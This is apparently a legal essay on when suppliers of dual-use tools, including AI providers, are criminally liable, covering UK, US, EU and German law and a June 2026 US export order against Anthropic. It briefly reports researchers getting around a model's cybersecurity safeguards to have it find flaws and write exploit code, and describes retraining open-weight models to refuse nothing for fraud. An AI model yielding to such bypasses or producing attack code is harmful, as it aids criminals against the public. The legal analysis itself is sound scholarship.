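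The same Act takes a stricter approach to SIM farms, devices that use five or more SIM cards and can send scam texts in bulk. Supplying one is an offence, punishable by a fine. The supplier has a safeguards defence if it proves that it took reasonable steps to check that the recipient had a good reason for having the device, that it kept a record of the sale, and that it either was selling in the course of a business or had a good reason of its own for possessing the device.

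Ministers may extend the SIM-farm rules to other articles, including software, only if they consider them "made or adapted for use in perpetrating fraud" over communications networks. A chatbot retrained to write scam messages could qualify, but a mainstream chatbot probably would not.

### Drug paraphernalia

In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered the case of an Iowa shop that sold pipes, bongs, scales and powders for diluting drugs. A 1986 federal law prohibited the sale of drug paraphernalia through interstate commerce, and defined paraphernalia as equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop's owner, Lana Acty, argued that the government had to prove she personally intended her customers to use the goods that way.

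Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, rejected this. "Designed" refers to how the manufacturer made the item, and "primarily intended" refers to how customers in general are likely to use it. He relied partly on the factors Congress had told courts to consider, such as the instructions supplied with an item, how a shop displays it, its share of the shop's sales and whether it has legitimate uses in the community. Courts can check most of these without knowing what the seller thought.

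The Court also required knowledge, because an objective definition alone might have made an innocent shopkeeper criminally liable. The seller must be aware that "customers in general are likely to use the merchandise with drugs". She need not want them to, know what any particular buyer plans, or know that her goods meet the legal definition.

This differs from the general awareness that the same Court later held insufficient to make a gun manufacturer an accomplice, because it concerns a larger proportion of customers. A gun maker knows that a few unidentified customers will commit crimes, whereas Acty, to be convicted, had to know that drug use was the likely use among her customers as a whole. The definition of the item also limits the offence, because it excludes most ordinary merchandise whatever the seller knew.

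The Court did not decide how the statute would apply to an ordinary merchant who sells only scales, razor blades and mirrors, because Acty's shop sold many items with hardly any use except with drugs. A general-purpose model is much more like a razor blade than like those items. Its provider knows that some users are criminals, but neither knows nor has reason to think that customers in general are. Someone who removes the refusal training from an open-weight model and sells it as a fraud assistant is in Acty's position.

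### Exports of exploits and spyware

Under export control law, an exporter must get a licence before sending a listed item abroad, and exporting without one is an offence. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each state enforces them through its own law.

In 2013 these states added controls aimed at companies that sell spyware to governments. They define "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that extracts or alters data or makes the device run outside instructions. The controls cover systems specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

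Security researchers objected when the US government proposed its version in 2015, fearing they would need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. In 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. The US rule took effect in March 2022.

A chatbot that writes exploits generates intrusion software in a literal sense, but the special design requirement excludes mainstream models, as does the similar wording in the Cybercrime Convention. A model trained for offensive hacking would be much harder to exclude.

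The American rule has a broad exception for cybersecurity exports, which lets testing firms send their tools to most customers abroad without a licence. The exception is narrower for government customers in many countries. It does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know, at the time of export, that the customer will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authority.

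The US export rules define this knowledge in 15 CFR 772.1. It includes near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Regulators can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided finding them out. "Reason to know" would ordinarily suggest negligence, but the regulation defines it the same way as "knowledge". An exporter who failed to notice anything may therefore have a good defence, unless they deliberately avoided finding out.

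"High probability" means more than a possibility, though the rules put no number on it. The test applies to the particular export, so a firm that sells a testing tool to two hundred foreign customers may be certain that one will misuse it and still have no reason to suspect any particular customer. Criminal punishment, of up to twenty years in prison, requires a wilful violation, but the government can impose civil fines without proving fault.

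Article 5 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 extends export controls to unlisted items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs authorisation if the national authority has told it that the items are or may be intended for use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns through its own checks that they are intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

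European Commission guidelines from 2024 interpret "aware" as positive knowledge, so a mere possibility of abuse is not enough. The guidelines also say that exporters should investigate, and an exporter's own checks can therefore give it the knowledge that triggers the duty. But under Article 5 it does not have to cancel the sale itself, because the authority then decides.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

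In June 2026 the US government used export law against the provider of a general-purpose model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was open to the public and had strong cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

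On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement therefore also applied to foreigners inside the United States, such as a French citizen using Fable in Chicago, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

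Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. The company had about ninety minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

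- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Commerce Department to inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

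Lawyers call a notice of the second kind an "is informed" letter. It makes the supplier's earlier state of mind irrelevant, since the government judges the risk and the company learns of its duty from the letter. Anyone who then deliberately continues without a licence can hardly plead ignorance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth.

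Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the risk justified the order. Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026), though the word had no legal role in the order.

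Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, cutting off Fable deprived any foreign intelligence service that could use the other models of very little.

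Four members of Congress, two from each party, made much the same point in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the "unacceptable risk" finding, whether other unrestricted models had the capability, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

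The larger legal question was whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export if the user received no source code or technology. Mayer Brown adds that a bill then before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

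Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the regulations. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its parameters or code. The government's best reply is that a rival can extract some of the model's ability by training its own model on a large number of those answers, a process called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can, with effort, work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release of controlled technology.

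The essay also discusses the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that each individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing some other controlled item. Britain's hacking-tool offence raises a similar question about whether the "article" is the whole model or each exploit it writes. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers, so it did not rely on Rozenshtein's theory.

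On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Three days later Lutnick allowed Mythos to be supplied without a licence to a list of approved organisations. He had found that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day.

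In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right in his withdrawal letter to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for a hearing.

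A rule on remote access to hardware followed in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, the rule left open whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

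### Item, recipient, circumstances or probability

| Rule | What the decision turns on | What the supplier or holder must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Theft Act 1968, s.25 | The holder's plan for the item | Intention that someone use it in a burglary or theft |
| Virginia's burglary-tool law | The item, which is evidence of the plan | Intent, which a court may infer from possession |
| Canada, s.351 | The item's suitability for break-ins | Knowledge of its past or intended criminal use |
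| 39 U.S.C. 3002a | The item and the recipient's trade | Knowingly posting it, for criminal punishment |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, s.149 | The circumstances | Nothing at first; intention or suspicion once the defendant raises the issue |
| US drug paraphernalia law | The item, judged by its design or likely use | Knowledge that customers in general are likely to use it with drugs |
| US cybersecurity export exception | The item, the recipient and the probability of misuse | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability |
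| EU Regulation 2021/821, Art. 5 | The item and its intended use | Notice from the authority, or awareness from the exporter's own checks |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | The recipient's nationality or location, after a government finding of risk | Nothing beforehand; the letter gives notice |

A test based on the item itself usually clears the provider of a mainstream model immediately, but it may still cover a person who retrains the model for fraud or intrusion. The hacking-tool treaties make roughly the same distinction.

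A rule based on who receives a tool can work without defining which tools are dangerous, but the supplier has to know who the customer is. A lockpick seller can ask for proof of the buyer's trade. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in one evening, so a restriction on foreigners ended up applying to everyone. The developer of an open-weight model cannot check recipients once strangers can pass the file to one another, although US export rules generally exclude published software anyway.

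Circumstances are most useful to a supplier who sees them before the sale, as a trader in signal amplifiers does. Section 149 was written for devices that change hands. It would fit a hosted chatbot awkwardly, because the suspicious conversation and the supply happen at the same time.

Drug paraphernalia law applies a probability test to customers in general, while the export exception applies one to a single shipment. A mainstream AI provider would normally be safe under both, because most of its users are honest and it has no reason to suspect any one of them. It would no longer be safe under the export test if a user's messages showed that he was planning a crime.

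## The case for punishing only suppliers who want the crime

Many of the rules described so far allow a conviction without proof that the supplier wanted anyone to commit a crime. Some lawyers, officials and software developers think that is a mistake for general-purpose tools. They believe the criminal law should punish AI providers only for acting with purpose, the most blameworthy mental state.

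The argument starts with companies that supply general tools. A phone company sells a florist and a drug dealer the same service at the same price. It knows that dealers use phones, but it could act on that knowledge only by investigating all its customers or cutting them all off. On this view, the company doesn't deserve blame for the dealer's crime because it doesn't want the crime to succeed.

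The other part of the argument is that if knowledge were enough for guilt, prosecutors would in effect decide which general tools may exist. Every popular tool has criminal users, and its maker knows this, so every such maker would be a criminal. British ministers came close to accepting this outcome when they told security researchers to rely on prosecutors not to charge them.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a version of this argument, quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that the creator of a model can no more guarantee that nobody will misuse it than the developer of a web browser or calculator can. If creators were liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses instead, for example in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

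### The "neutral tools" statement

The US Justice Department has accepted much of this argument, at least for cryptocurrency. On 21 August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of its Criminal Division, told an industry conference that the law should generally not blame "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" when other people misuse their work (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He said that someone who contributes code to an open-source project is not guilty unless they specifically intend to assist a crime. He also promised that the department would not use indictments to make law.

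Galeotti was discussing digital assets, and his firmest commitments concerned a statute on unlicensed money transmission. But he also called the law "technology neutral", and Just Security infers that the department is now less likely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent. That is a reasonable inference about current policy, but a later administration can change the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

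The statement also leaves open who counts as the developer of a neutral tool. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, federal prosecutors in New York asked in 2026 to retry Storm for conspiracy to launder money. Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The government alleges that Storm knowingly helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion in stolen funds, some of it taken by North Korean hackers. Prosecutors can accept everything Galeotti said and still bring such a case, because they think Storm took part in the laundering.

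### Sugar and morphine

Since the 1940s, American courts have been working out when a supplier joins in a customer's crime. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. The jury convicted several people of conspiracy, including five dealers in sugar, yeast and cans. The evidence against the dealers was thin. One sugar dealer had visited a restaurant that the distillers used, on one occasion to collect money for the Red Cross. A grocer had refused a distiller credit because the distiller's business was "too risky".

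The appeals court threw out the five convictions even assuming the dealers knew what their goods were for. The Supreme Court agreed with the result for a narrower reason. A conspiracy is an agreement, and a person cannot join an agreement he does not know about. A dealer can know that a customer distils illegally without knowing that he conspires with others to do so. Prosecutors had not charged the dealers with helping the distilling itself, so the Court did not decide whether they were guilty of that.

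Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, also a criminal case, the mail-order drug company that supplied a small-town doctor with morphine tried to rely on this ruling. It argued that it had only made lawful sales to a man it knew was breaking the law. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction for conspiring with him, reasoning in two steps.

The Court began with knowledge, because nobody can intend to further a plan he doesn't know about. What a seller knows depends partly on what he sells. Anyone might buy sugar, so a large order proves little about what the seller knew. Morphine was already a restricted drug, and an order far beyond a doctor's needs could only mean that he was supplying it illegally. The Court drew the same contrast between hunting rifles and machine guns, whose usual private buyers were gangsters.

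The company's knowledge still did not amount to intent, but the Court found further evidence of intent in how it did business. It offered half-price discounts on narcotics and listed morphine tablets in lots of up to 5,000, when many competitors stopped at 100. The country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers, but about 27 per cent of 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences were this company's customers. When the authorities suggested dropping the discounts, the company lowered its basic price by the same amount. It once returned part of the doctor's order with a red sticker recommending that he anticipate his future needs, and three days later he ordered another thousand tablets. Discounts cannot do much to increase lawful demand for morphine, so the company could expect extra profit only from unlawful demand. The Court called this "informed and interested cooperation".

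In a footnote, the Court said that a seller who keeps selling to a known criminal may still not be guilty of conspiracy if the seller does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

A general-purpose model is much more like sugar than morphine, since almost anyone may have a good reason to use it heavily. The comparison to sugar is weaker for a model that its provider restricts to vetted customers because of what it can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Odd behaviour by one of those customers would give the provider more reason for suspicion than the same behaviour by a member of the public. But Congress restricted morphine, and a court might hesitate to hold a company's voluntary caution against the company.

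### Three civil cases

The Court's three recent rulings on suppliers all came in civil cases, but they still matter for criminal law. In two of them, the Court built its test from the criminal law of aiding and abetting. Civil plaintiffs also face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors, so facts too weak for a civil claim of aiding and abetting are very unlikely to support a criminal charge of it.

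*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting the terrorist group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities. It still unanimously rejected the claim, because aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

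The companies had given ISIS no special treatment. Leaving its accounts up was a failure to act, and the family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who misuse a service. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes a passage in which Justice Clarence Thomas compared the platforms to phone companies. He wrote that a phone company does not aid and abet a drug deal, even if its conference-call feature makes the sale easier.

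AI providers can rely on much of this argument. But the Court stressed that the platforms mostly passed on what billions of people had written, and a chatbot gives a fraudster more substantial help by writing his message for him. Under *Taamneh*, the more substantial the help, the less evidence of a guilty mind a plaintiff needs. A court could therefore require somewhat less proof of an AI provider's state of mind, but it would still need some.

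Two years later, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico could have succeeded by identifying particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, as most such plaintiffs do, or by showing help so pervasive and deliberate that it covered the illegal sales as a whole, but it did neither. The manufacturers sold through distributors they did not control, and Mexico could not plausibly allege that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. Open-weight developers are in a similar position because their models reach users through any number of strangers. This part of the ruling helps hosted providers less, since they often deal with users directly.

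The latest case is the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices about connections used to pirate music, and a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. In March 2026, the Court reversed the decision against Cox.

Under the Court's test, a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that. A plaintiff can prove this intention in only two ways:

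- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts. Some file-sharing companies had done so by marketing their software as a tool for piracy.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984 because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

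Cox had done neither. Its internet service plainly had lawful uses, and the company had sent warnings and suspended accounts. Knowing that some customers were pirates and doing too little about it was not enough to make Cox liable.

A mainstream AI assistant would easily pass this test, so the test appeals to people who want a purpose rule. But *Cox* is the weakest of these precedents for criminal law. The Court reasoned partly that judges should be slow to extend this kind of copyright liability because judges, not Congress, created it. That reason no longer applies once a legislature has written an offence. The other cases are also limited, because they concern suppliers accused of sharing in someone else's wrong, and a legislature writing a tool offence may require less than purpose.

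### Speech and bomb-making instructions

AI providers also have an argument that lockpick sellers lack, because chatbots mostly supply text. Laws that punish distributing information also affect publishers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* argues that journalists should care about *Taamneh* because they cover terrorists and terrorism. A newspaper that explains how a bomber avoided airport security can be fairly sure that some readers will have criminal intentions. Its editors could print the story under a purpose test, but would have to drop it if general awareness were enough for guilt.

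Congress kept roughly to this limit even for bombs. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information on how to do so. The law applies only if the defendant intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is twenty years.

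A chemistry textbook's author is therefore not guilty, even if she is certain that one of her readers will eventually build a bomb. But a tutor who gives a lesson to a man who has announced his plan to build one is guilty, even if the tutor hopes the bomb will fail. The tutor's guilt is awkward for the purpose view, since he may want only his fee. Its defenders can reply that he chose to help one known bomber, and so sided with the bomber in a way that the textbook author did not. That reply is fair, but it makes knowing a particular person's plan sufficient for guilt, at least for the most dangerous information.

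### Backpage and FedEx

*Artificial Guilt?*, the Just Security guide, compares two American prosecutions to show what evidence of purpose looks like in practice.

Backpage was a classified advertising website, and many of its advertisements were for prostitution. In 2018 the Justice Department seized the site and indicted seven people, relying partly on a statute that requires a specific intent to promote or facilitate an unlawful business. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, coached advertisers on wording that would pass the site's rules, and limited how many reports the site sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children. When its rival Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win the customers. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified, and a jury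 convicted three other officers in 2023.

FedEx shipped drugs for online pharmacies that sold them to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. A 2014 indictment alleged that drug regulators and members of Congress had repeatedly warned the company, and that it kept some pharmacies as customers even after their owners had been arrested. Its competitor UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial in San Francisco before Judge Charles Breyer, who had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent. He asked to hear from two federal drug agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without giving a reason.

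Just Security draws three signs of purpose from the contrast between Backpage and FedEx: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them. Backpage's editing and coaching were useful only to people selling something illegal. FedEx shipped parcels for the pharmacies as it did for everyone else, and the pharmacies were a small part of its business.

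The signs are plausible, but two cases are limited evidence, and one of them ended without a ruling. If the agents had told FedEx to stop, the trial might have gone differently.

### Two chatbots

Suppose a man retrains an open-weight model until it refuses nothing and sells subscriptions on a forum where members trade stolen card numbers. His advertisement calls the model "uncensored" and shows a message in the style of a well-known bank. Subscribers get a library of ready-made scam scripts, and he answers questions about avoiding spam filters. All three signs point to purpose, since his help is detailed, his customers are mostly fraudsters, and he designed the business for them. He would also lose under *Cox*, if a court applied that test to fraud, because his advertisement induces the crime. The model itself is not tailored to crime in the Court's strict sense, since it can also write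 poems.

Calling the model "uncensored" would not be enough by itself to convict the seller. A crime novelist may want a model that will write about murder, and a security tester may want one that will write attack code. A seller who offers the same file to the general public, with no scripts and no forum, makes misuse easier without taking any particular user's side. Just Security counts deliberately configuring a model to bypass safety filters as evidence of purpose. That seems right if the seller did it for criminals, but much less clear if he did it because refusals annoyed his customers.

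Two of the signs do not point to purpose in the case of a mainstream assistant used by hundreds of millions of people, since most of its users are honest and its business depends on them. Detail is harder to assess, because the assistant may give a fraudster more specific help than Backpage's staff ever gave an advertiser. But, as with the hacker's exploit, its advice is not evidence of what anyone at the company intends. The relevant evidence is detailed help from employees, such as writing a guide to getting round their own safeguards, or answering a fraudster's support ticket as the seller of LuminosityLink did for hackers.

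A smaller company can move from one category to the other. Just Security predicts that courts will look at how much of a provider's user base is criminal, and at internal messages about attracting or keeping such users. A start-up that never advertised to fraudsters could find that most of its revenue comes from them. It would be in legal trouble once its managers began making plans that depended on those customers.

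### The company that knows and does not care

The obvious objection to this test is that it acquits a company that knows its customers are misusing its product and keeps selling to them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised this objection in *Cox*, in an opinion joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's test far too narrow. Under it, she wrote, an internet provider could sell a connection without risking liability to a customer who tells it that his last provider cut him off after years of piracy.

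The evidence in *Cox* gave the objection some factual basis. The music companies pointed out that Cox had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement during the period in question, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that the notices identified.

Defenders of the purpose test reply that prosecutors don't need a confession, because juries routinely infer purpose from conduct. The morphine company was convicted even though no one produced a letter saying it wanted the doctor to supply addicts. If a company gives criminals discounts, special features or advice, a jury may conclude that it wants their business and therefore wants them to commit their crimes.

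This reply works against a company that changes its behaviour for criminals, but not against one that serves them on the same terms as everybody else, as most indifferent companies do. Such a seller has considerable freedom under the footnote in *Direct Sales*, even when it knows the buyer's plans.

Sotomayor would go further. She noted that common-law courts can treat a person as intending a result that he knows is substantially certain to follow from his act. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may have aided the shooting even if he would prefer that it didn't happen. She thought this rule didn't reach Cox because a notice identified only a connection, and the pirate could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A hosted AI provider may have the user's account, payment card and description of his plan. If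 a member of staff has read that description and leaves the account open, the provider has most of the knowledge that Cox lacked.

People who hold the purpose view must therefore either accept Sotomayor's extension or acquit the provider that reads a fraudster's messages and renews his subscription. If they accept the extension, specific knowledge is enough and their rule is no longer strictly about purpose. If they acquit, they can still follow Howard in preferring to regulate uses, but that applies to such a company only where a regulator has power over it.

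Punishing only suppliers who want the crime also gives the others no legal reason to take precautions. Congress had offered internet providers protection from copyright claims if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that this protection would no longer do anything under the rule his client wanted. Providers would be safe without such a policy. A pure purpose test would likewise treat an AI company that spends heavily on catching fraudsters exactly like one that never looks.

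## The case for punishing suppliers who accept that misuse is likely

A person can do wrong without wanting the harm that follows. Suppose a company tests its image generator before release and finds that anyone can get sexual images of children from it just by asking. An engineer reports that a filter would take a week to build and would stop most of these requests. The managers would rather not have abusers as customers, but they release the model without the filter to meet their launch date. Under a purpose test they are innocent, because nobody at the company wanted the images to exist.

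People who favour a broader test would punish these managers because they foresaw a serious crime, could have made it much rarer by delaying the launch by only a week, and supplied the tool anyway. In effect, they decided that avoiding the delay mattered more than reducing the harm to children. They had conditional intent if they were content to accept the images in order to launch on time, and were reckless if they hoped for the best while consciously taking a risk they could not justify.

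Unlike the phone company that defenders of the purpose test cite, the image company could have taken a precaution that left honest users alone. A broader test would also give companies a legal reason to look for such precautions. Its supporters can also point out that English and German courts already convict suppliers who did not want the crime, though the two countries set different limits.

### Belief under the Serious Crime Act

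The *Serious Crime Act 2007* contains three general offences of helping crime, which apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. For each of them, the defendant must do something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence. They differ in the state of mind they require:

- Under section 44, he must intend to encourage or assist the offence. Foreseeing that his act would help is not enough to show intention.
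- Under section 45, he must believe that someone will commit the offence and that his act will encourage or assist it.
- Under section 46, he must believe that someone will commit one or more of several offences, and that his act will encourage or assist at least one of them. He need not have any belief about which.

The supplier can be guilty even if nobody goes on to commit the crime, as with a tool offence. The maximum sentence is usually the same as for the crime he expected.

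Section 47 lowers the standard a little. The supplier must believe that someone will do the criminal act, but he need only be reckless about whether that person will have the guilty mind the crime requires. A supplier can therefore be guilty if he believes that a customer will send messages posing as a bank and consciously ignores an unjustified risk that the customer is dishonest.

Prosecutors have used these offences against sellers of benzocaine, a local anaesthetic that drug dealers also mix with cocaine to increase its bulk. In one judgment published by The National Archives, two men faced a section 46 charge for supplying benzocaine, acids and other chemicals as cutting agents. The Court of Appeal rejected their argument that the offence was too vague to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights.

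The sentences can be long. According to LCCSA's *R v Mark Watling* (2012), the Court of Appeal approved a starting point of fifteen years for a man who imported large amounts of benzocaine and supplied it for cutting cocaine. In The National Archives' *Rowlands, R v*, the trial judge accepted that a benzocaine seller did not know for certain whether his customers dealt in Class A or Class B drugs. She still started from the maximum for Class A, the more serious category, and then adjusted the sentence.

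A conspiracy charge would have required more. In WLR Daily's summary of *Regina v Dang (Manh Toan) and others* (2014), an appeal about people who supplied equipment for producing drugs, a supplier had to share the producer's purpose to be guilty of conspiracy. A "generalised awareness" that the equipment might have an unlawful use was not enough. Prosecutors who can prove belief but not a shared purpose may therefore still succeed under the 2007 Act.

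But the supplier must actually hold this belief. In another case in The National Archives, a trader named Hall told the jury that he had thought benzocaine was a legal high and had never believed that anyone would cut cocaine with it. If the jury believes a seller on such a point, he is not guilty, however careless he was.

Section 46 fits a large AI provider well. Suppose a company's fraud team reports every month that some users have written scam messages with its chatbot. Its managers then believe that users will commit more frauds and that the chatbot will help with at least one. On the wording alone, that belief is enough, even if they cannot name the user or the fraud. But the section has been used against suppliers to the drug trade, and a court might hesitate to apply it to a service whose users are mostly honest.

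The managers could not avoid liability by arguing that a fraud would happen only if their filter failed, because under section 49 it is enough to believe that someone will commit the offence if certain conditions are met. The prosecution must also prove that the supplier believed its own act would help. Section 49's rule on conditions does not extend to that belief, so a company that trusted its filter completely could still argue that it did not believe its act would help.

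The offences apply to a supplier anywhere in the world who knows or believes that the crime might take place at least partly in England or Wales. However, prosecutors may bring a case against online service providers established in the European Economic Area only where this is necessary and proportionate on grounds of public policy.

Most providers would therefore depend on section 50, under which a person is not guilty if he proves that he acted reasonably in the circumstances he knew of or reasonably believed in. The factors the court must consider include the seriousness of the expected crime, his claimed purpose and any authority he claims to have acted under. A mainstream chatbot company with ordinary safeguards would probably succeed with this defence, but the company that skipped a week's work on a filter against child abuse images would find it much harder.

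Under section 50, the supplier must prove that its conduct was reasonable. In a recklessness offence, by contrast, prosecutors must prove that the risk was unjustified. Legal commentators have attacked the 2007 offences in general. In its 2013 review, *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007*, the House of Commons Justice Select Committee complained that the government had described "trenchant criticism" as "interest".

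In English law, sections 45 and 46 cover a supplier who accepts misuse, but only if he believes that a crime *will* happen. The hacking-tool offence requires only a belief that criminal use is "likely". A hobbyist who releases a model thinking that someone may well misuse it, without being sure, is therefore not covered by sections 45 and 46.

### Conditional intent in Germany

Under section 27 of the German Criminal Code, anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime is guilty as an aider. The aider must have intent regarding both the crime and his own contribution to it, and conditional intent is enough. In a 1996 ruling in the online case-law collection HRRS, the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man who had certified the value of gemstones for a fraudster. He did not know exactly how the fraudster would use the valuations, but this was no defence.

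A ruling reproduced by Omnilex (2017) states that a person may already be an aider if he willingly gives an offender a decisive means of committing a crime, and so consciously raises the risk that someone will commit a crime with it. This wording fits the supply of tools.

If German courts stopped there, almost any shop could face prosecution, so they give extra latitude to "neutral" conduct, meaning the ordinary acts of a trade or profession. BGH (2025), a decision of the Federal Court of Justice, concerned a construction manager who hired subcontractors although he knew that the man running them was evading social security contributions. Hiring the firms, renting rooms to their workers and recommending a tax adviser were not criminal help, because they were useful to the man's building business whether or not he cheated. The court still upheld the finding of guilt on three counts, because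 the manager had also helped the man move contracts between short-lived companies and had kept misleading records.

Under the court's test for neutral conduct, a helper's guilt depends on what he knows. If he knows that the other person's sole aim is to commit a crime, even an everyday service is criminal help. If he merely thinks criminal use is possible, he is normally not guilty. He is guilty, however, if he recognised a risk of crime so high that, by helping, he in effect set out to support someone visibly inclined to crime.

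That exception resembles a likelihood test, but it concerns the person who receives the help. A gun dealer may recognise such a risk in a customer who is shouting threats. An AI company could rarely recognise it when a stranger opens an account, though it might after reading the stranger's messages.

### The Cyberbunker

German courts also ask how specific the helper's idea of the crime was. In BGH (2024), the Federal Court of Justice held that a helper need not know the details but must at least consider the crime's central features possible, meaning what kind of wrong it is and what it attacks. This rule had striking consequences in BGH (2023), the Cyberbunker case.

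The defendants ran a data centre in a former NATO bunker in western Germany and rented out servers to anonymous customers, who made more than 90 per cent of their payments by value in bitcoin. They promised to host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and to keep customers online "no matter what". They left about 80 per cent of abuse reports unread. One marketplace on their servers handled 239,617 illegal drug sales in under three years.

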